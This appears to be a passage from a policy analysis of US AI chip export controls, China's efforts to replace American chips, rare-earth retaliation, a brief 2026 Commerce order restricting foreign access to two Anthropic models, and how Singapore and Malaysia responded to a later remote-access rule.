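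Policy towards China also loosened for a time. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips, including Nvidia's H200. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), a seller can ship no more than half as many units of a product to China as it ships to American users, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

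Few sales seem likely to follow. Nvidia assumes no sales of data-centre computing to China in its forecast of about $130 billion in revenue for the quarter ending in January 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

### How far China has replaced American chips

China has spent heavily on chip production. The trade body SEMI tracks sales of chipmaking equipment.

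| Year | Equipment sales to China |
|---|---|
| 2019 | $13.5 billion |
| 2020 | $18.7 billion |
| 2021 | $29.6 billion |
| 2022 | $28.3 billion |
| 2023 | $36.6 billion |
| 2024 | $49.6 billion |

Sales of chipmaking equipment to Chinese buyers rose by 75 percent between 2022 and 2024. But much of this equipment was foreign, and China still provided a third of ASML's revenue in 2025. Some buyers were probably stockpiling machines before the rules tightened again. Although the spending is good evidence that China wants its own chip industry, it does little to show that the industry has become independent.

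Output is a better measure. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's main chip, the Ascend 910C, could do 780 trillion calculations a second, compared with 2,500 trillion for Nvidia's newest chip at the time. On those figures, Huawei's 2025 output would have at most the computing power of about 62,000 Nvidia chips, fewer than a single large cloud company might buy.

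Some of that output was not fully Chinese either. In October 2025 TechInsights took apart several 910C chips and found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

Huawei has made progress since then, but its chips still trailed Nvidia's by a wide margin in September 2026, and its newer Ascend 950 line was in limited production, according to *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026). Huawei can partly make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together, but this uses more electricity.

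Chinese AI companies' choices also suggest that the gap matters, since they would have little reason to use American chips if they had equally good ones at home. Some have rented American chips in Southeast Asian data centres because they could not import them, according to eNCA's *Singapore seeks 'trusted access' to AI chips after US curbs* (2026). DeepSeek used Nvidia chips to train its V4 model.

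### What China would have done anyway

China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and announced self-sufficiency targets in its "Made in China 2025" plan a year later. Its equipment purchases more than doubled between 2019 and 2021, before the October 2022 controls. The controls therefore cannot be credited with all the growth that followed.

But the earlier growth may also have been partly a reaction to American pressure. The United States had restricted sales to the Chinese technology companies ZTE in 2018, Huawei in 2019 and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in 2020. A worldwide chip shortage in 2021 also encouraged chipmakers everywhere to expand. No year in the table clearly shows what China would have done without American restrictions.

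In September 2025, Chinese regulators told large technology companies to stop ordering an Nvidia chip that the United States still allowed them to buy. This makes it harder to argue that more American sales would keep China dependent, because the Chinese government can block purchases.

Supporters of sales reply persuasively that Chinese AI companies strongly preferred Nvidia's chips before the controls, and that Beijing would have harmed those companies by forcing them to use worse ones. American controls removed Huawei's best competitor from its home market without Beijing having to take the blame. Huawei's new customers had to adapt their software to its chips, which made the chips more useful to later customers.

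A simple calculation shows why the two sides disagree. Suppose the United States can either stop selling now or continue selling and keep the threat of stopping. Let *d* be the value of each year in which China lacks the chips, and *v* the value of each year in which the United States holds the threat. China would be able to do without American chips after *T*<sub>stop</sub> years if sales stopped, and after *T*<sub>sell</sub> years if they continued. Stopping is the better choice if

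$$\frac{d}{v} > \frac{T_{\text{sell}}}{T_{\text{stop}}}$$

If the controls shorten China's dependence from 15 years to 10, denial is the better choice only if a year of it is worth at least 1.5 times as much as a year of holding the threat. If China would take 10 years either way, a year of denial only has to be worth slightly more than a year of holding the threat. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The formula also gives every year equal weight. Someone who expects the next few years of AI development to matter most would stop selling sooner, even if China caught up earlier as a result.

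Keeping the threat to cut off chip sales in reserve is useful to the United States only if it would use that threat for some other purpose, such as deterring an attack on Taiwan. If it never intended to bargain with the chips, it would lose little leverage by refusing to sell them.

### Why refusing a sale costs little during a shortage

Federal Reserve economists found in their study of share prices that past export controls were expensive for American suppliers. When the United States suddenly required export licences for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly because it had designed the chip for China and could not easily sell its inventory elsewhere.

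*American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, a May 2026 policy paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that chipmakers no longer lose many sales when exports to China are restricted. AI companies want far more chips than factories can make, so other buyers will take the chips that China does not get. TSMC's chief executive said in late 2025 that demand for its advanced production was about three times what the company could supply.

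Refusing a sale costs the seller the difference between what the refused buyer would pay and the value of the best alternative use of the same production capacity. In an invented example, a Chinese company offers $30,000 for a chip that costs $8,000 to make. If every factory is full and an American company would pay $29,000, refusing the Chinese offer costs the seller $1,000. If there are no other buyers, the seller saves only the production cost and loses $22,000.

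Consistent with this argument, Nvidia moved some of its capacity at TSMC to its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, in March 2026, after regulatory uncertainty had held up sales of the H200 to China. OpenAI, Google and other American companies had already ordered Vera Rubin chips. Older chips use the same scarce wafers, memory and packaging as new ones, so CNAS doubts that any exporter can honestly certify, as the January rule requires, that sales to China take no supply from American customers.

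In November, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about double the figure a year earlier. It might have earned more if Chinese companies had been bidding for the same chips, because extra buyers push up prices. During a shortage, then, part of what Nvidia loses from export controls goes to its American customers as lower prices.

The chip shortage will eventually end. In April TSMC's chief executive did not expect supply to meet demand until 2027, while the head of SK Hynix thought the memory shortage could continue until 2030. Chipmakers have often built too much capacity after past shortages. If they do so again, American companies will want their Chinese customers back, but those customers may have adapted to Huawei's products by then.

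CNAS's argument also mainly concerns what the seller loses. In response to the concern about lost leverage, CNAS argues that China is already spending billions on its own chips and that hardware alone does not lock in customers. If that is right, the United States gives up little by refusing to sell, but it also had less leverage to begin with than supporters of the controls sometimes suggest.

CNAS recommends that the United States sell chips aggressively to allies and warns that China could otherwise win other markets, as Huawei did with 5G mobile networks. In a shortage, however, an ally that cannot get Nvidia's chips may buy Huawei's even if Washington has granted every licence requested.

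### China's rare-earth licences

China can retaliate with restrictions of its own because it refines most of the world's rare earths, which go into magnets for cars, electronics and weapons. In April 2025, two days after Donald Trump announced large tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Officials issued the licences slowly, and some carmakers had to stop production lines within weeks.

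In late May the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted the restriction in early July, after China agreed to speed up its rare-earth licences. So China used its control of rare earths to regain access to another layer of the AI stack.

In October 2025 China announced much wider controls, which would have covered some foreign-made goods containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. American export rules apply to foreign factories in a similar way. After Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of the month, China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States did the same with its Affiliates Rule, which had worried the Dutch government in the Nexperia case.

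Unlike the United States with its most advanced chips, China resumes sales when it gets something in return. This gives customers less reason to find other suppliers, but some have begun to do so anyway. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine. The department also guaranteed the company a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for ten years, nearly twice the market price at the time.

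The US government's obligation to pay even if Chinese supplies become cheap again is much stronger evidence of substitution than a speech about resilience. But MP Materials did not expect to open its large new magnet plant until 2028. China has therefore lost some future leverage by making its threat, but it still has several years to use what remains.

### The order that shut off two Anthropic models

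The American order to Anthropic in June 2026 affected friendly countries as much as rivals. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the company a private letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

The government was concerned about computer security. A US company had told senior officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). People could then use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and common to other AI models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

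Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. The government also approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the order at the end of June, less than three weeks after imposing it.

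On the same day as Lutnick's second letter, another AI developer said the government had asked it to give its new models to a small group of partners first, and that it was doing so. A foreign customer that switched from Anthropic to another American company would therefore have faced a similar risk.

### Whether the government had the legal power

The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Officials have often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese buyers. Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

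The letter relied on two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown identifies several weaknesses in this reasoning. The Act covers information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, but the letter did not identify one. Even the AI Diffusion Rule had covered only a model's trained parameters. The military intelligence regulation applies to particular countries, but the letter extended the restriction to every foreign person.

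The letter also treated sending requests to a model as an export, although the model never leaves its servers. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think BIS lacks that power now.

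The models' reported capabilities gave the government a factual basis for its concern. Mayer Brown suggests a narrower reading of the letter, in which officials wanted to control dangerous output and did not claim authority over AI models in general. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to strike down the order.

The legal doubts are little reassurance to foreign governments, because users lost access the same day, before a court could have ruled against the order. In the economic model described earlier, a dominant country keeps more customers if it can commit to using its power sparingly. A private letter based on a disputed reading of the law has the opposite effect, even if the officials who sent it had good reasons and withdrew it quickly.

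### Money and statements after the order

In Britain, the order gave people a vivid example of dependence on other countries, and Hazell's remark about the "off switch" was a typical reaction. But the Sovereign AI Fund and the UK AI Hardware Plan came before the order.

The chip contracts of December 2026 therefore do not measure Britain's response to the order. The extra money ministers announced that month for the test laboratory and the Durham supercomputer may do so, but it came to only about £15 million. Reynolds warned that Britain could lose access to the newest models if it passed an AI law, which suggests that dependence can also make a government more accommodating.

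Canada and the European Union also made their largest commitments before June. Canada set aside C$2 billion for domestic AI computing in 2024, and the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres in February 2025. These commitments are evidence of an older worry about dependence. An effect of the order would be visible only if either government enlarged its programme, brought it forward or moved public services away from American models.

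Users can replace models much faster than chips. A company that uses a model through an API can often switch to another within days, and it can download a Chinese open-weight model that nobody can switch off. If a country is losing leverage, foreign customers should therefore start changing models well before any new chip plant opens. A disruption of less than three weeks may have been too short to change many habits, though it could still affect which supplier a bank or ministry chooses when its contract ends.

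### Chips in other countries' data centres

The United States returned to controlling hardware with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule aims to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they cannot import. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for an export control.

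The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. It applies even if the customer is a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company. Because the licence is for the chips, the government does not have to claim that renting out computing power is an export.

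The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H200s, or about a seventh of the number of Nvidia chips in Britain's Isambard-AI. According to Morrison Foerster, operators must add together data centres that work as one system, so they cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's computing across several buildings.

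Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, as Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials think buyers there are more likely than usual to pass them on. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file regular reports. A Malaysian company therefore needs a licence to equip a data centre in Malaysia, while an American competitor can do so without one. Domestic ownership makes the Malaysian company more exposed to foreign decisions, although supporters expect it to protect a country from them.

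This exemption should limit the damage to American leverage, at least for a while, because the five countries can still rent Nvidia's chips from American cloud companies. But they become more dependent on those companies, which gives a cautious government a stronger reason to look for an alternative.

### Singapore asks for trusted access

Singapore had particular reasons to respond carefully. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of sending Nvidia chips on to China. The company had reportedly made deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

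The Singapore government said it was exploring how to "facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies", eNCA reported. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, stressed that Singapore cooperated with Washington in many areas and that American AI companies were still opening offices in the city (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). The prime minister, Lawrence Wong, went further and offered to help the United States check how companies there use AI chips (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*).

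AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026) reports that two weeks after the rule appeared, the American official Jacob Helberg praised Singapore's cooperation and suggested that it could help set the standard for trusted AI data centres. So far, the rule has increased American influence in Singapore. Singapore cooperated because it is a small country with a large data-centre industry and no comparable supplier elsewhere.

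If a country tolerates evasion, the rule also lets officials impose import restrictions, add licence requirements or blacklist companies, Stan reports. Singapore may therefore have made its offer out of fear of these penalties as well as a need for chips.

### Malaysia considers Huawei

Malaysia looks like a better example of a country turning away from the United States. In September, Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) reported that the government was leaning towards Huawei for a $494 million project to give the country more control over its data. It was considering Huawei's 910C chip, although the Trump administration had warned in 2025 that using it anywhere could violate American rules. If it chose Huawei, Malaysia would be the first foreign government known to have chosen Chinese accelerators over American ones.

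But these discussions took place two months before the November rule, so they cannot be a reaction to it. Malaysia had signed nothing by early September. The government regarded the choice as purely commercial, according to one person familiar with its thinking cited in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of the Bloomberg report. Huawei was also competing to build a data centre for the Egyptian government, so American officials worked on a rival offer.

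Malaysia said it would comply with the November rule. The government asked Washington for clarification and planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects of the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Malaysia had good reason to cooperate. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The possible Huawei project is worth about 0.5% of that amount.

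Even a small order could matter if it gave Huawei a working example to show other governments. But Huawei's supply is limited, so every chip it sends to Malaysia is one that a Chinese company cannot use. China might not be able to supply enough chips to a government that wanted to replace American ones on a large scale.

The Huawei discussions may also have helped Malaysia without leading to a purchase. A credible alternative can help a buyer get better terms from its current supplier, as the American counteroffer in Egypt suggests.

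### Telling substitution from talk

Governments and companies may talk about replacing American technology because they want better terms, public support or a subsidy. Actions that are hard to reverse, such as signing an order, taking delivery or moving an important service to new hardware, are more informative.

| Place | What people have said or considered | What has happened | What would be strong evidence of substitution |
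|---|---|---|---|
| China | AI companies should buy Chinese chips | Huawei makes accelerators, but some companies still rent or use Nvidia's | Leading models trained entirely on chips made in China |
| Malaysia | Huawei might supply a national AI project | The government told data centres to follow American rules | A delivered Huawei system that runs public services |
| Singapore | Companies need "trusted access" | The government offered to help with American checks | New data centres built around non-American chips |
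| Britain | Foreigners hold the "off switch" | The government bought chips under a plan that predates the order | Public bodies moving important services to models they run themselves |

Delivery figures alone can be misleading, because a buyer may choose Huawei during a shortage when Nvidia has sold out, then return to Nvidia when supplies improve. The best evidence would come from customers who could buy American chips at a normal price and without a licence but still chose something else. It would also help to know how much of the new hardware they use, since a government can buy a domestic system for political reasons and leave it idle.

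A researcher would also have to separate the effect of a restriction from changes that were already under way. The November rule could be studied this way because it singled out five countries. Suppose Huawei's share of new AI chips in those countries rises from 2 percent to 8 percent over two years, while its share in similar countries outside the rule rises from 2 percent to 6 percent. The rule would then likely account for only 2 points of the 6-point rise.

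The comparison could understate how much leverage the United States had lost, because governments outside the rule may fear that they will be next and start to look for other suppliers too.
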